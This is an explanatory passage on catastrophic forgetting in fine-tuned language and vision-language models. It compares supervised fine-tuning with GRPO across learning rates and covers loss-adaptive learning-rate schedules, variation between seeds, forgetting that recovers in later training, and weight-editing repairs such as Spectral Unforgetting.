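For this reason, self-generated text can't reveal an improvement. In the Australia example, the original model would write "Sydney" half the time, and the fine-tuned model would score worse for being more accurate. The samples also reflect the model's habits. Those from R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model, often contain the word "Wait" even though nobody has asked a question. Skills that the model rarely uses without prompting may hardly appear.

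It may be possible to estimate forgetting without any old text. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, measured KL divergence from the original model on the new task alone. A curve based on this divergence explained forgetting with an $R^2$ of 0.96 in a small image-classification network and 0.71 in language models.

Later results are mixed. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found a moderate positive correlation between divergence and forgetting on one dataset but often a negative one on another, though each comparison included only six fine-tuned models. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) found no association for models trained with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. Divergence on the new task may help a developer decide which checkpoints to examine first, but it's too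 unreliable to replace testing the old abilities.

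## One learning rate, one run: how method comparisons mislead

Studies of forgetting often compare training methods and conclude that a model retains more with one than with another. But they measure forgetting in particular runs, each with its own learning rate, batch size, length and seed. In one experiment described below, a model lost 33 points of earlier ability after supervised fine-tuning with one learning rate and batch size, and none with another. A curve from a single setting may therefore not represent the method in general.

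### Supervised fine-tuning against GRPO

In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce answers that someone else wrote. In GRPO, the reinforcement learning method from the last section, the model generates several answers to each question. Training then makes the answers that score above the group's average more probable and the others less probable. Researchers call this on-policy training because the model learns from its own outputs.

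*On-Policy Adaptation Mitigates Hyperparameter-Sensitive Forgetting in Vision-Language Models*, a 2026 study, compares supervised fine-tuning with GRPO by training Qwen2.5-VL on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with various learning rates and training durations. GRPO caused very little forgetting across these settings, but forgetting under supervised fine-tuning depended heavily on them. High learning rates improved accuracy on the new images but caused catastrophic forgetting in other domains. An experimenter who chose the learning rate by accuracy on the new images alone would tend to pick one that made supervised fine-tuning look terrible.

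This effect can be large in text models. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, found that reinforcement learning forgot less than supervised fine-tuning in both Llama and Qwen models, and attributed this to the on-policy data. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, reran part of that comparison three times per setting. They took the original learning rates for supervised fine-tuning from the released training script, then tried lower rates and smaller batches. The table gives average changes in percentage points. The score for earlier abilities is the average of five other tests, including maths and refusing harmful requests.

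| Model and new task | Method | Learning rate, batch size | New task | Earlier abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, MMLU | Supervised, original | $5 \times 10^{-5}$, 128 | +9.34 | −33.00 |
| | Supervised, gentler | $1 \times 10^{-5}$, 16 | +12.13 | +0.55 |
| | GRPO | $5 \times 10^{-6}$, 32 | +11.95 | −1.22 |
| Llama 8B, IFEval | Supervised, original | $5 \times 10^{-5}$, 128 | +22.56 | −25.92 |
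| | Supervised, gentler | $5 \times 10^{-6}$, 32 | +18.16 | −1.60 |
| | GRPO | $5 \times 10^{-6}$, 32 | +21.39 | −1.97 |
| Llama 1B, MMLU | Supervised, original | $1 \times 10^{-4}$, 128 | +4.32 | −24.00 |
| | Supervised, gentler | $2 \times 10^{-5}$, 16 | +6.23 | −2.72 |
| | GRPO | $5 \times 10^{-6}$, 32 | +8.65 | −0.09 |
| Llama 1B, IFEval | Supervised, original | $1 \times 10^{-4}$, 128 | +26.25 | −20.77 |
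| | Supervised, gentler | $2 \times 10^{-5}$, 16 | +24.61 | −3.88 |
| | GRPO | $5 \times 10^{-6}$, 32 | +21.60 | −0.26 |

(IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions about the form of its answer.)

GRPO looks far better than supervised fine-tuning with the original settings, but with the gentler ones, supervised fine-tuning matches it on MMLU in the larger model and retains slightly more. GRPO is still better on both measures for MMLU in the smaller model, so the rerun doesn't show that the two methods are equivalent. The rerun also used only one GRPO setting per case, so it's unclear how much GRPO would have gained from a similar search.

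On MMLU, the gentler runs used smaller batches and so took eight times as many steps, which brought the sum of their learning rates over all steps to 1.6 times the original total. That sum is therefore a poor guide to forgetting, which further weakens the rough calculation about the unequal learning rates in Singh's AEGIS experiment.

Joshi and colleagues also looked for warning signs they could check without testing the old abilities. Neither the loss on the new task nor the size of the weight changes differed noticeably between the damaging and harmless settings.

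How much a model retains under GRPO depends on the task. CIFAR's photographs of animals and vehicles are familiar to a vision-language model. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) used recent tasks that the model knew less well, and found that reinforcement learning still caused catastrophic forgetting. In *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Visual Continual Learning with Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026), a model trained with GRPO on ten groups of ImageNet-R images, one after another, had a forgetting score of about 20 ± 5. For robot models, *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) found that avoiding forgetting required a large pre-trained model and LoRA as well as on-policy training.

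### A bound on forgetting per step

If high learning rates cause forgetting, one remedy is to lower the rate only when the risk of forgetting is greatest. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (May 2026) proposes a schedule called FINCH that does this, based on a bound on how much the loss on old tasks can rise in one training step.

Let $\eta$ be the learning rate, $L$ the loss on the current batch of new examples and $g$ the gradient of that loss. Plain gradient descent changes the weights by $-\eta g$. If the network's inputs, weights and derivatives stay within fixed limits, the log-probability of any old answer can change by at most

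$$G\,\eta\,\lVert g \rVert + \tfrac{1}{2}H\,\eta^2 \lVert g \rVert^2$$

where $G$ and $H$ are constants that limit the slope and curvature of that log-probability.

The next step is to replace the gradient with the loss. The gradient is small when the model's predictions $p$ are close to the target $q$, and a standard result called Pinsker's inequality limits the distance between them:

$$\lVert p - q \rVert_1 \le \sqrt{2\,\text{KL}(q \,\|\, p)} \le \sqrt{2L}$$

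So $\lVert g \rVert$ is at most a constant times $\sqrt{L}$. Substituting this gives

$$\Delta L_{\text{old}} \le C_1\,\eta\sqrt{L} + C_2\,\eta^2 L$$

For small learning rates the first term dominates. FINCH keeps that term constant by setting $\eta$ to a base rate divided by $\sqrt{L}$, with a cap of $5 \times 10^{-5}$ and some smoothing of the loss. Here is an example with a base rate of $1 \times 10^{-5}$, leaving out the smoothing:

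| Loss on the batch | $\eta\sqrt{L}$ at a constant rate of $2 \times 10^{-5}$ | FINCH's learning rate | $\eta\sqrt{L}$ with FINCH |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | $4 \times 10^{-5}$ | $0.5 \times 10^{-5}$ | $1 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| 1 | $2 \times 10^{-5}$ | $1 \times 10^{-5}$ | $1 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| 0.25 | $1 \times 10^{-5}$ | $2 \times 10^{-5}$ | $1 \times 10^{-5}$ |

At a constant rate, the bound allows four times as much forgetting per step at the start of this run as at the end.

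This is an upper limit, though, and actual forgetting may be far below it. The limit is also looser when the loss is low. If the correct token has a probability of 0.1, the distance between prediction and target is 1.8 and the formula's limit is 2.15. At a probability of 0.9, the distance is 0.2 and the limit is 0.46, more than twice the distance.

A bigger gap is that the proof covers plain gradient descent, while the experiments used AdamW. AdamW divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its usual size, so a smaller gradient doesn't produce a proportionally smaller step. The $\sqrt{L}$ in the bound therefore doesn't directly apply to AdamW, and the case for FINCH has to rest on its experimental results.

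### How the baselines were tuned

The experiments covered two models and three tasks: answering in Galician, chemistry questions, and facts about invented authors. Forgetting is the average change on four general benchmarks. The last three columns give the score on the new task, followed by that change in points:

| Model | New task | Standard fine-tuning | Small fixed rate | FINCH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
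| Qwen3-4B | Authors | 83.5 / −9.6 | 65.8 / −1.5 | 83.3 / +0.1 |
| | Chemistry | 62.5 / −10.9 | 56.7 / +0.6 | 65.0 / −1.6 |
| | Galician | 89.0 / −14.3 | 77.5 / −0.7 | 90.0 / −2.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | Authors | 83.3 / −9.0 | 69.5 / −1.4 | 84.3 / −1.2 |
| | Chemistry | 55.8 / −9.6 | 51.7 / −0.1 | 56.7 / +1.7 |
| | Galician | 97.0 / −8.5 | 94.0 / −1.8 | 98.5 / −0.5 |

The changes across the six settings add up to a loss of 61.9 points for standard fine-tuning and 3.9 for FINCH, which the paper reports as a 93% reduction. The average loss per setting was about 10.3 points for standard fine-tuning and 0.7 for FINCH.

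The researchers tried six learning rates and two batch sizes for standard fine-tuning, but they kept the checkpoint with the best validation score on the new task, without considering forgetting. In the CIFAR experiments, that rule would favour the high learning rates that caused catastrophic forgetting. They also chose FINCH's base learning rate by grid search, but did not state what the search optimised.

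The small fixed learning rate is the more informative baseline. For each setting, the researchers picked the largest rate that lowered validation benchmark scores by less than 2 points. The total loss with this baseline was 4.9 points, so an ordinary low rate achieves nearly all of the headline 93% reduction. FINCH's main advantage is its substantially higher score on the new task, between 4.5 and 17.5 points above the small rate, with similar forgetting.

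Still, the comparison uses one point from each method. The choice was among only six learning rates, so the next one up might have lost 2.1 points and scored much better on the new task. The paper also reports no repeated runs or error bars. Its chemistry scores are all consistent with a 120-question test, on which FINCH's 2.5-point lead over standard fine-tuning with Qwen would be three questions. Chance could easily explain the difference between 3.9 and 4.9, but it is unlikely to explain the large drop under standard fine-tuning, which appears in all six settings.

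### Comparing methods at equal task performance

A fairer test trains each method at a range of learning rates and stores several checkpoints from each run. Every checkpoint becomes a point on a graph, with its score on the new task on one axis and its forgetting on the other. For method $M$ and a required score $a$, the figure to compare is

$$F_M(a) = \min\{\,F : \text{a checkpoint of } M \text{ scores at least } a \text{ on the new task}\,\}$$

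Plotting this for every $a$ gives the method's frontier. If one method's frontier lies below the other's throughout, that method forgets less at every level of learning. If the frontiers cross, the better method depends on how much the user needs the model to learn.

Shenfeld and colleagues used this approach to compare supervised fine-tuning with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. They trained dozens of models, kept those within 2 points of the frontier and fitted a curve through them. At equal task performance, the models trained with reinforcement learning forgot less than those trained with supervised fine-tuning. This held for maths, chemistry and tool use tasks, and in a robot model. This is much stronger evidence than a comparison of single runs.

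This doesn't settle the matter. When Joshi and colleagues used the same chemistry questions with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, supervised fine-tuning raised its chemistry score by 34.6 points and lowered its score on earlier abilities by only 1.4. Their learning rate and batch size were within the range that Shenfeld and colleagues had searched for a smaller Qwen model. The two studies measured earlier abilities with different benchmarks, which may explain some of the disagreement. Joshi's team also had trouble reproducing the amount of forgetting in a later study led by Shenfeld, and could not find the reason.

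One can also turn the comparison round and ask how much each method learns within a fixed forgetting budget. Joshi and colleagues did this for supervised fine-tuning and self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT). In SDFT, the model writes its own answer and learns to match the predictions of a copy of itself that has seen a correct example. The table shows the best gain on each new task, with the standard deviation over three seeds:

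| New task | Method | At most 2 points lost | At most 3 points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | Supervised | 34.6 ± 1.2 | 35.6 ± 2.2 |
| | SDFT | 31.2 ± 1.8 | 36.0 ± 0.5 |
| Tool use | Supervised | 25.1 ± 1.2 | 28.5 ± 2.6 |
| | SDFT | 27.1 ± 2.6 | 28.5 ± 2.6 |
| Bar exam | Supervised | 7.3 ± 0.3 | 7.3 ± 0.3 |
| | SDFT | 8.6 ± 1.2 | 18.5 ± 1.9 |

Allowing one more point of forgetting turns a clear lead for supervised fine-tuning into a tie on chemistry, and a near-tie into an 11-point lead for SDFT on the bar exam. A paper that reported only one column would mislead readers about both tasks.

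The search can favour the method with more candidates. SDFT has an extra setting to tune, so it had 42 candidates here against 21 for supervised fine-tuning, which gave it more chances of a lucky best result. The study limited this advantage by choosing the best candidate on one set of questions and reporting its score on another. It did this for every dataset except tool use, which had too few questions to split.

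Papers that propose a new method often tune the methods they compare less evenly. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning via Explicit Distributional Control*, report that standard fine-tuning degraded earlier abilities by over 53% on two tasks, while their own method degraded them by under 5%. They gave every method the same training budget, but took the baselines' settings from the original papers or from "comparable search ranges", and selected them by performance on the new task where validation data existed, so some of the 53% may come from the selection rule. *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) takes the useful precaution of training a competing method, SDFT, at five or six learning rates and comparing each run with a single run of its own method. The lowest rate tried for SDFT was $2 \times 10^{-5}$, so SDFT could have retained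 more at a lower one.

### Variation between questions and between seeds

A frontier built from single runs can still be wrong by chance. One source of error is the choice of test questions, which the bootstrap intervals discussed for OK-VQA estimate. Another is the training seed. If an experimenter trains $K$ models with different seeds and tests them all on the same $N$ questions, the uncertainty in the average score is roughly

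$$\text{SE}^2 \approx \frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}}^2}{K} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{question}}^2}{N}$$

More questions don't reduce the first term, and more seeds don't reduce the second.

The tool-use test has only 97 questions. In one of Joshi and colleagues' comparisons, three runs of supervised fine-tuning averaged 67.35% on it, with a standard deviation of 0.59 points. The standard error from the choice of questions is about 4.8 points, eight times as large. Runs with different seeds can therefore agree closely even when it is very uncertain how the models would do on other questions.

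Several studies from 2025 and 2026 report how much retention varies between seeds. In Joshi and colleagues' runs, the standard deviation of average performance on earlier abilities was mostly below 0.8 points, but it reached 1.7 for supervised fine-tuning on the bar exam. Averaging over five to nine test categories reduces this variation, so the spread on a single benchmark could be larger.

The spread also depends on the training recipe. *When Synthetic Data Hurts* (2026) fine-tuned models that find relevant skills for AI agents and measured recall, the share of correct items that appeared in the top ten results. Over three seeds, the standard deviation of recall was close to zero for a cautious low-rank recipe, but it reached 11.5 percentage points on one test set for an aggressive recipe with nothing to limit forgetting. A single run would therefore be nearly useless for judging the aggressive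 recipe, though fairly safe for the cautious one.

Fine-tuning can also damage a model's earlier safety training. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) trained groups of five models that differed only in their seeds. Harmfulness rose above the original model's level in every case, but the size of the increase varied with the seed. In the most extreme case, a small Llama model's harmfulness score ranged from 0.73 to 0.82.

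Scores on the new task also vary, which moves a point along the other axis of the graph. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports a variance of 18.22 over five seeds on RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. That is a standard deviation of about 4.3 points. Two methods that score equally on the task in one run may therefore score differently in the next.

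### Three seeds and two rankings

Suppose two methods reach the same score on the new task, and an experimenter trains each with three seeds. These are invented figures for forgetting, in percentage points:

| | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 1.2 | 4.6 | 3.8 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| Method B | 2.4 | 2.9 | 2.5 | 2.6 | 0.3 |

With seed 1 alone, method A forgets half as much as method B, a difference of 1.2 points. If the test has several thousand questions and the paired standard error is 0.3 points, that difference is four standard errors. This is conclusive evidence that these two trained models would differ on more questions of the same kind, but method B forgets less with the other two seeds and on average.

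The average doesn't establish that B is better, either. Its lead is 0.6 points, and the standard error from the seeds is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1.8^2 + 0.3^2}{3}} \approx 1.05$$

Three runs give only a rough estimate of the spread, so the 95% interval extends about four standard errors each way instead of the usual 1.96. The interval is about −3.7 to 4.9 points. If the standard deviations stayed the same, the experimenter would need around 35 runs of each method to narrow it to 0.6 points either way.

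Three seeds are plenty for a difference as large as the one between −33.00 and +0.55 in the Llama experiment, where the standard deviations were 0.39 and 0.17.

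## Forgetting that partly reverses in later training

Repeated runs can confirm that accuracy fell, but the loss may still reverse in later training. Zhu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *How to Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills*, trained vision-language models on five skills in a row. Scores on general benchmarks fell sharply when the models learned to count objects, then mostly recovered when they learned to answer medical questions. The researchers think that counting practice made the models too likely to output numbers, and that later training corrected this. There is good evidence that the models kept much of the ability they seemed to have lost, but it is less certain that a bias towards numbers had hidden it.

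### Five skills in a row

The main model was LLaVA-OneVision, which has a 7-billion-parameter language model. It learned the skills in this order:

1. choosing a bird's species from 32 options (CUB200)
2. counting objects (PixmoCount)
3. answering questions about medical images (PathVQA)
4. answering questions about text in images (TextVQA)
5. reading analogue clocks (TimeClock)

Each stage made one pass through its dataset, starting from the previous stage's checkpoint, with no examples from earlier stages. After each one, Zhu and colleagues tested the model on eight other benchmarks: AI2D and ScienceQA (school science), ChartQA, DocVQA and InfoVQA (charts, documents and infographics), and RealWorldQA, SeedBench and MMStar (mixed visual questions). They repeated the sequence with two other models. These are the average scores on the eight benchmarks, in percent, when training adjusted all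 the weights:

| Model | Start | Birds | Counting | Medical | Text | Clocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision 7B | 76.4 | 76.5 | 62.7 | 73.9 | 74.1 | 65.5 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 8B | 59.8 | 48.9 | 37.2 | 49.7 | 52.7 | 27.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 77.9 | 70.0 | 15.3 | 50.8 | 71.5 | 60.4 |

LLaVA-OneVision lost 13.8 points while learning to count and regained 11.2 in the medical stage. Qwen lost 54.7 points and regained all of them over the next two stages. The scores of all three models then fell again while they learned to read clocks.

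Stopping the LLaVA-OneVision experiment after the bird stage would have shown no forgetting. Stopping it after the counting stage would have suggested catastrophic forgetting, with a loss of 13.7 points from the start, but two stages later the loss was only 2.3 points. The final loss also depends on the order of the tasks. It was 10.9 points in this sequence but averaged 27.4 across three orders, including this one, so the other two, one of which ended with counting, must have averaged about 36.

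Stopping early can also hide damage that comes later. In *Cross-Modal Forgetting and Transfer in Unified Multimodal Post-Training*, Colasurdo, Slobozhan and colleagues (2026) found that a single LoRA run on Janus-Pro-7B, which both interprets and generates images, did no measurable harm to abilities outside the training task. After three runs in a row, the model had lost the capability it learned one run earlier, and its perplexity on general text ($e^L$ for a loss of $L$) had risen 10- to 100-fold or more.

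The changes also varied by benchmark. LLaVA-OneVision scored 81.4% on AI2D before the counting stage, 57.9% after it, and 80.4% after the medical stage. Its scores on SeedBench and MMStar fell by only about a point during the counting stage, then fell slightly further during the medical stage, so the recovery in the average came from the other six benchmarks.

### A bias towards numbers

Zhu and colleagues suggest that a model can reduce its loss on counting examples either by learning to count better or by making numbers more probable whatever the prompt. The second would harm its answers to other questions, much like template overfitting. Later training on a task with more varied answers would penalise the unwanted numbers and so reverse the bias.

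The models' captions fit this explanation. After the counting stage, one version of LLaVA-OneVision captioned a photo of knitted boots "There are 2 boots that are grey and orange." It could still recognise boots and colours, but it had turned the description into a count. After the medical stage, it described the boots normally again.

Qwen's scores after training on counting are even clearer evidence of a problem with its output. It got 0.1% on AI2D, 0.4% on ScienceQA and 0.0% on both SeedBench and MMStar. These are multiple-choice tests, on which random guessing would score far higher, so the model had almost certainly stopped answering with valid letters. On ChartQA, where many answers are numbers, it still scored 54.2%. Qwen's learning rate was four times the main rate for the LLaVA models, which may help explain why its scores fell so much further.

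### The counting-bias probe

To measure the bias, Zhu and colleagues tracked how strongly a model favours numbers when nobody has asked it to count:

1. They listed 38 number tokens: the ten digits and words such as "two" and "Twenty".
2. They picked 100 captioned images and used the same ones for every checkpoint.
3. Each checkpoint wrote a caption for each image, always choosing the most probable token.
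4. At every position in the caption, they recorded the probability of the most likely number token, even if the model chose a different token.
5. They averaged these probabilities over each caption, then over the 100 images.

In symbols, with $C$ for the set of number tokens and $T_i$ for the length of caption $i$, the score is

$$\text{bias} = \frac{1}{100}\sum_{i=1}^{100}\frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{j=1}^{T_i}\max_{v \in C}\, p(v \mid \text{image } i,\ \text{caption so far})$$

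Suppose a model writes an eight-token caption containing one number, to which it gave a probability of 0.95, and the most likely number at each of the other seven positions has a probability of 0.01. The caption scores about 0.13, while an ordinary caption with 0.01 at every position scores 0.01. At 20 tokens, the caption with one number would score only 0.06, so the probe's score also depends on caption length.

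The researchers applied the probe to checkpoints from five ways of training LLaVA-OneVision to count. The rank correlation between number bias and the average benchmark score was −0.84, where −1 would mean that every checkpoint with a higher bias had a lower score. This strong correlation doesn't establish that the bias caused the forgetting, because both tend to grow as training continues. The distance the weights have moved also tends to grow, and it might correlate with forgetting just as well. In addition, checkpoints from the same run aren't independent evidence.

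Zhu and colleagues then tracked the bias through the first three training stages. In the versions that forgot most, it rose sharply during training on counting, as benchmark scores dropped, and fell during medical training, as the scores partly recovered. They suggest that the recovery was incomplete because medical training introduced a bias towards other tokens, but their probe covers only numbers, so it can't test this.

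The account also fits the pattern of damage across tasks. The researchers trained all the weights of the original model on one task at a time. Training on the two tasks with numerical answers, counting and clock reading, lowered the benchmark average by 9.0 and 5.4 points respectively. None of the other three tasks lowered it by more than 0.9 points.

### Training only some of the weights

If forgetting comes from a shift in the output, training that limits the shift should reduce it. Zhu and colleagues recommend two ways of doing this. One trains only the attention blocks. The other trains part of each MLP block, which computes

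$$\text{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{down}}\big(\phi(xW_{\text{gate}}) \odot xW_{\text{up}}\big)$$

where $\phi$ is a fixed function and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. $W_{\text{gate}}$ and $W_{\text{up}}$ determine which features are active, and $W_{\text{down}}$ determines what those features add to the model's running calculation. The second recipe trains the first two matrices and freezes $W_{\text{down}}$.

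The table shows LLaVA-OneVision's average gain on each new task, then the change in the benchmark average by the end of the sequence. The LLaVA-OneVision figures are averages over three task orders, and the others come from one order. All figures are in percentage points.

| Weights trained | Gain on new task | Benchmarks, LLaVA-OneVision | Benchmarks, LLaVA-NeXT | Benchmarks, Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
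| All | +29.9 | −27.4 | −32.0 | −17.5 |
| MLP blocks | +31.1 | −15.7 | −16.3 | −10.9 |
| MLP blocks except $W_{\text{down}}$ | +30.5 | −2.1 | −8.7 | −4.6 |
| Attention blocks | +24.9 | −0.6 | −7.7 | +0.6 |

Zhu and colleagues say in an appendix that the attention result surprised them and helped suggest their explanation, so it isn't an independent test. They then predicted that freezing $W_{\text{down}}$ would help the model retain more, and it did. LLaVA-OneVision still learned almost as much as it did when they trained the whole MLP, so it didn't retain more simply by learning less.

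Even so, freezing $W_{\text{down}}$ changes more than the output bias, because it also leaves a third fewer MLP weights to train. Freezing $W_{\text{up}}$ instead would show whether the choice of matrix matters. Freezing $W_{\text{down}}$ also doesn't rule out a bias towards numbers, because the model can still activate existing number features more strongly. With this recipe, Qwen's benchmark average still fell from 75.8% to 66.1% during the counting stage.

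A third method trains the whole MLP but penalises predictions that differ from the previous checkpoint's on the new task's examples. After training on the counting task, LLaVA-OneVision's benchmark average was 75.3% with this penalty and 72.2% without it.

The researchers also compared what each layer added to the token scores and found that most of the shift came from the last few layers. Freezing the last five of 28 layers prevented much of the forgetting and reduced learning only a little. But *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* reports large improvements from freezing the bottom layers of text models, so showing that freezing some layers helps doesn't establish where forgetting begins.

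These experiments give causal evidence that the choice of weights and the penalty affect forgetting, but they don't isolate the number bias as the cause. A more direct test would leave the counting-trained model's weights unchanged and subtract a fixed amount from the scores of the 38 number tokens before it answers. If its multiple-choice performance recovered, the bias would have been hiding the ability.

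### Other explanations for the recovery

The medical stage might have restored a useful answer format rather than removed a general bias. PathVQA's answers are "yes", "no" or a short medical term, which is closer to the short answers in DocVQA than to the letters in SeedBench. Qwen's results partly fit this explanation. After the medical stage, Qwen had recovered to 76.1% on DocVQA but only 24.6% on SeedBench. However, its SeedBench score then rose to 68.9% after the text stage, although TextVQA's answers aren't letters either.

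*SEFE* (2025) separates "superficial" forgetting, in which a model answers in the wrong style, from "essential" forgetting, in which the style is right but the content is wrong. It recommends training each task with several answer styles so that superficial forgetting doesn't hide essential forgetting. A useful control for the recovery would be to train on the same medical questions with the answers coded as numbers. If benchmark scores then stayed low, the varied answers, not the medical content, must have caused the recovery.

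Another possibility is that the models used related data to relearn what they had lost. Training on medical images seems unlikely to reteach a model to read charts, and training the original LLaVA-OneVision on PathVQA alone lowered its benchmark average by 0.9 points. This is only a partial control, because the original model still had those abilities, so the test can't show whether a model that had lost them would relearn them.

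Qwen's bird scores are much better evidence against relearning. It scored 81.4% on bird species before any training, 93.5% after the bird stage, 0.2% after counting, 12.1% after the medical stage and 92.6% after the text stage. Questions about text in images can't plausibly have taught it to tell 200 kinds of bird apart, let alone to the level it had reached through bird training, so the knowledge must have survived in the weights. The bird score also recovered when the researchers trained only Qwen's language model. It fell from 93.8% to zero and eventually returned to 91.5% after the model learned to read clocks.

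Noise can't explain changes this large, particularly when all three models show them. Performance also recovered after counting in another task order, where the next task was birds. Noise could explain smaller differences, such as LLaVA-OneVision's rise from 73.9% to 74.1% in the text stage. Repeated runs with different seeds would show how much the size of each recovery varies.

*Continual Adaptation Across Modalities* (2026) reports a similar recovery in Janus-Pro, which was trained on seven tasks in sequence. The model's MMBench score fell to 17.53 after a captioning task, then returned to within 0.6% of its peak. Its MMMU score declined from 24.92 to 15.72, so recovery on one benchmark doesn't guarantee recovery on another.

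The models might also have recovered with any further training, even on counting. Continuing the counting stage for about 600 steps, the length of LLaVA-OneVision's medical stage, would test this. A bias towards numbers helps with every counting question, so there is little reason to expect more counting to remove it, but text models can recover without a change of task.

### Old facts that return without a new task

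Palit and colleagues trained a small transformer on facts about two groups of fictional people. The answers for group A, such as home towns, came from one pool and those for group B from another. They then fine-tuned the model on new people whose answers all came from B's pool. Its recall of the facts about group A collapsed, then partly returned as it learned the new facts, even though the fine-tuning data didn't include group A. Recall later declined slowly.

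At the lowest point of the collapse, the token scores for all group A questions had shifted similarly towards the answers in B's pool. When the researchers subtracted the average shift from the scores, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained. This is close to a direct test of the number-bias explanation, and it shows that the shift caused the collapse in this model.

Palit and colleagues found that a larger language model, OLMo 2 1B, became worse at recalling old facts and then recovered when it was fine-tuned on invented people, whose names gave no clue to the answers. When it was fine-tuned on real products and their manufacturers, its recall never recovered. They think this is because the type of product gives a clue to the manufacturer, so the common shift stays useful and training doesn't remove it.

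Editing the weights still restored most of the lost recall. The edit used singular value decomposition, which splits a weight change into a sum of simple components of different strengths, and removed the strongest component from each matrix's change. Removing a random component of the same size had no effect. So even when further training never reverses a loss, the loss can be mostly a failure to retrieve facts the model still stores.

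### What Spectral Unforgetting restores

Abro and Tahir (2026), in *Spectral Unforgetting*, also repair models without retraining, but they do almost the reverse. They keep the strongest components of each weight change and remove the weaker ones, which they regard as noise from training. For a square matrix, they keep only components more than about 2.86 times as strong as the median one. The repaired matrix is

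$$W^* = W_{\text{base}} + \Delta^*$$

where $W_{\text{base}}$ is the original matrix and $\Delta^*$ is what remains of the change.

Their most dramatic example is Qwen3.5-4B, fine-tuned on medical exam questions:

| Test | Original | Fine-tuned | Repaired | Average of original and fine-tuned weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 93.0 | 1.1 | 81.6 | 85.9 |
| MedQA (the new task) | 63.1 | 75.3 | 75.5 | 75.4 |

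The repair restored most of the maths score without losing the medical gain. Simply averaging the two sets of weights did the same and gave a slightly higher maths score.

Across two models, seven tasks and nine benchmarks, fine-tuning lowered 30 of the 126 scores by at least 3 points. The repair reversed 80.9% of this damage on average, compared with 76.3% for weight averaging. It had a clearer advantage in preserving improvements on other benchmarks, keeping 73.1% of them while weight averaging kept 55.8%. Each fine-tuned model came from a single seed. The repair could also do new damage. Fine-tuning Qwen on logical reasoning questions changed its TriviaQA score by less than 3 points, but the repair then lowered the score to 28.9%, about 19 points below the original model's.

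Abro and Tahir conclude that some of the loss comes from a removable part of the weight change. Their results support this and show that most of the damage to maths wasn't needed for the medical gain. But they don't show that the fine-tuned model still had its mathematical ability, because the repair uses the original weights. Undoing the whole weight change would restore the maths score to 93.0% even if fine-tuning had erased that ability completely. The same caution applies to *HyperRepair* (2026), because the repair pathway it generates and adds beside the fine-tuned weights might supply some of the missing ability.

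The bird scores are stronger evidence that the ability survived, because the later training had no access to earlier weights. A first check on the maths collapse would be to read the fine-tuned model's replies. A model trained on medical multiple-choice questions may solve the maths problems but answer with a letter. If so, a different prompt or a more lenient scoring rule would recover much of the score from the fine-tuned weights alone.
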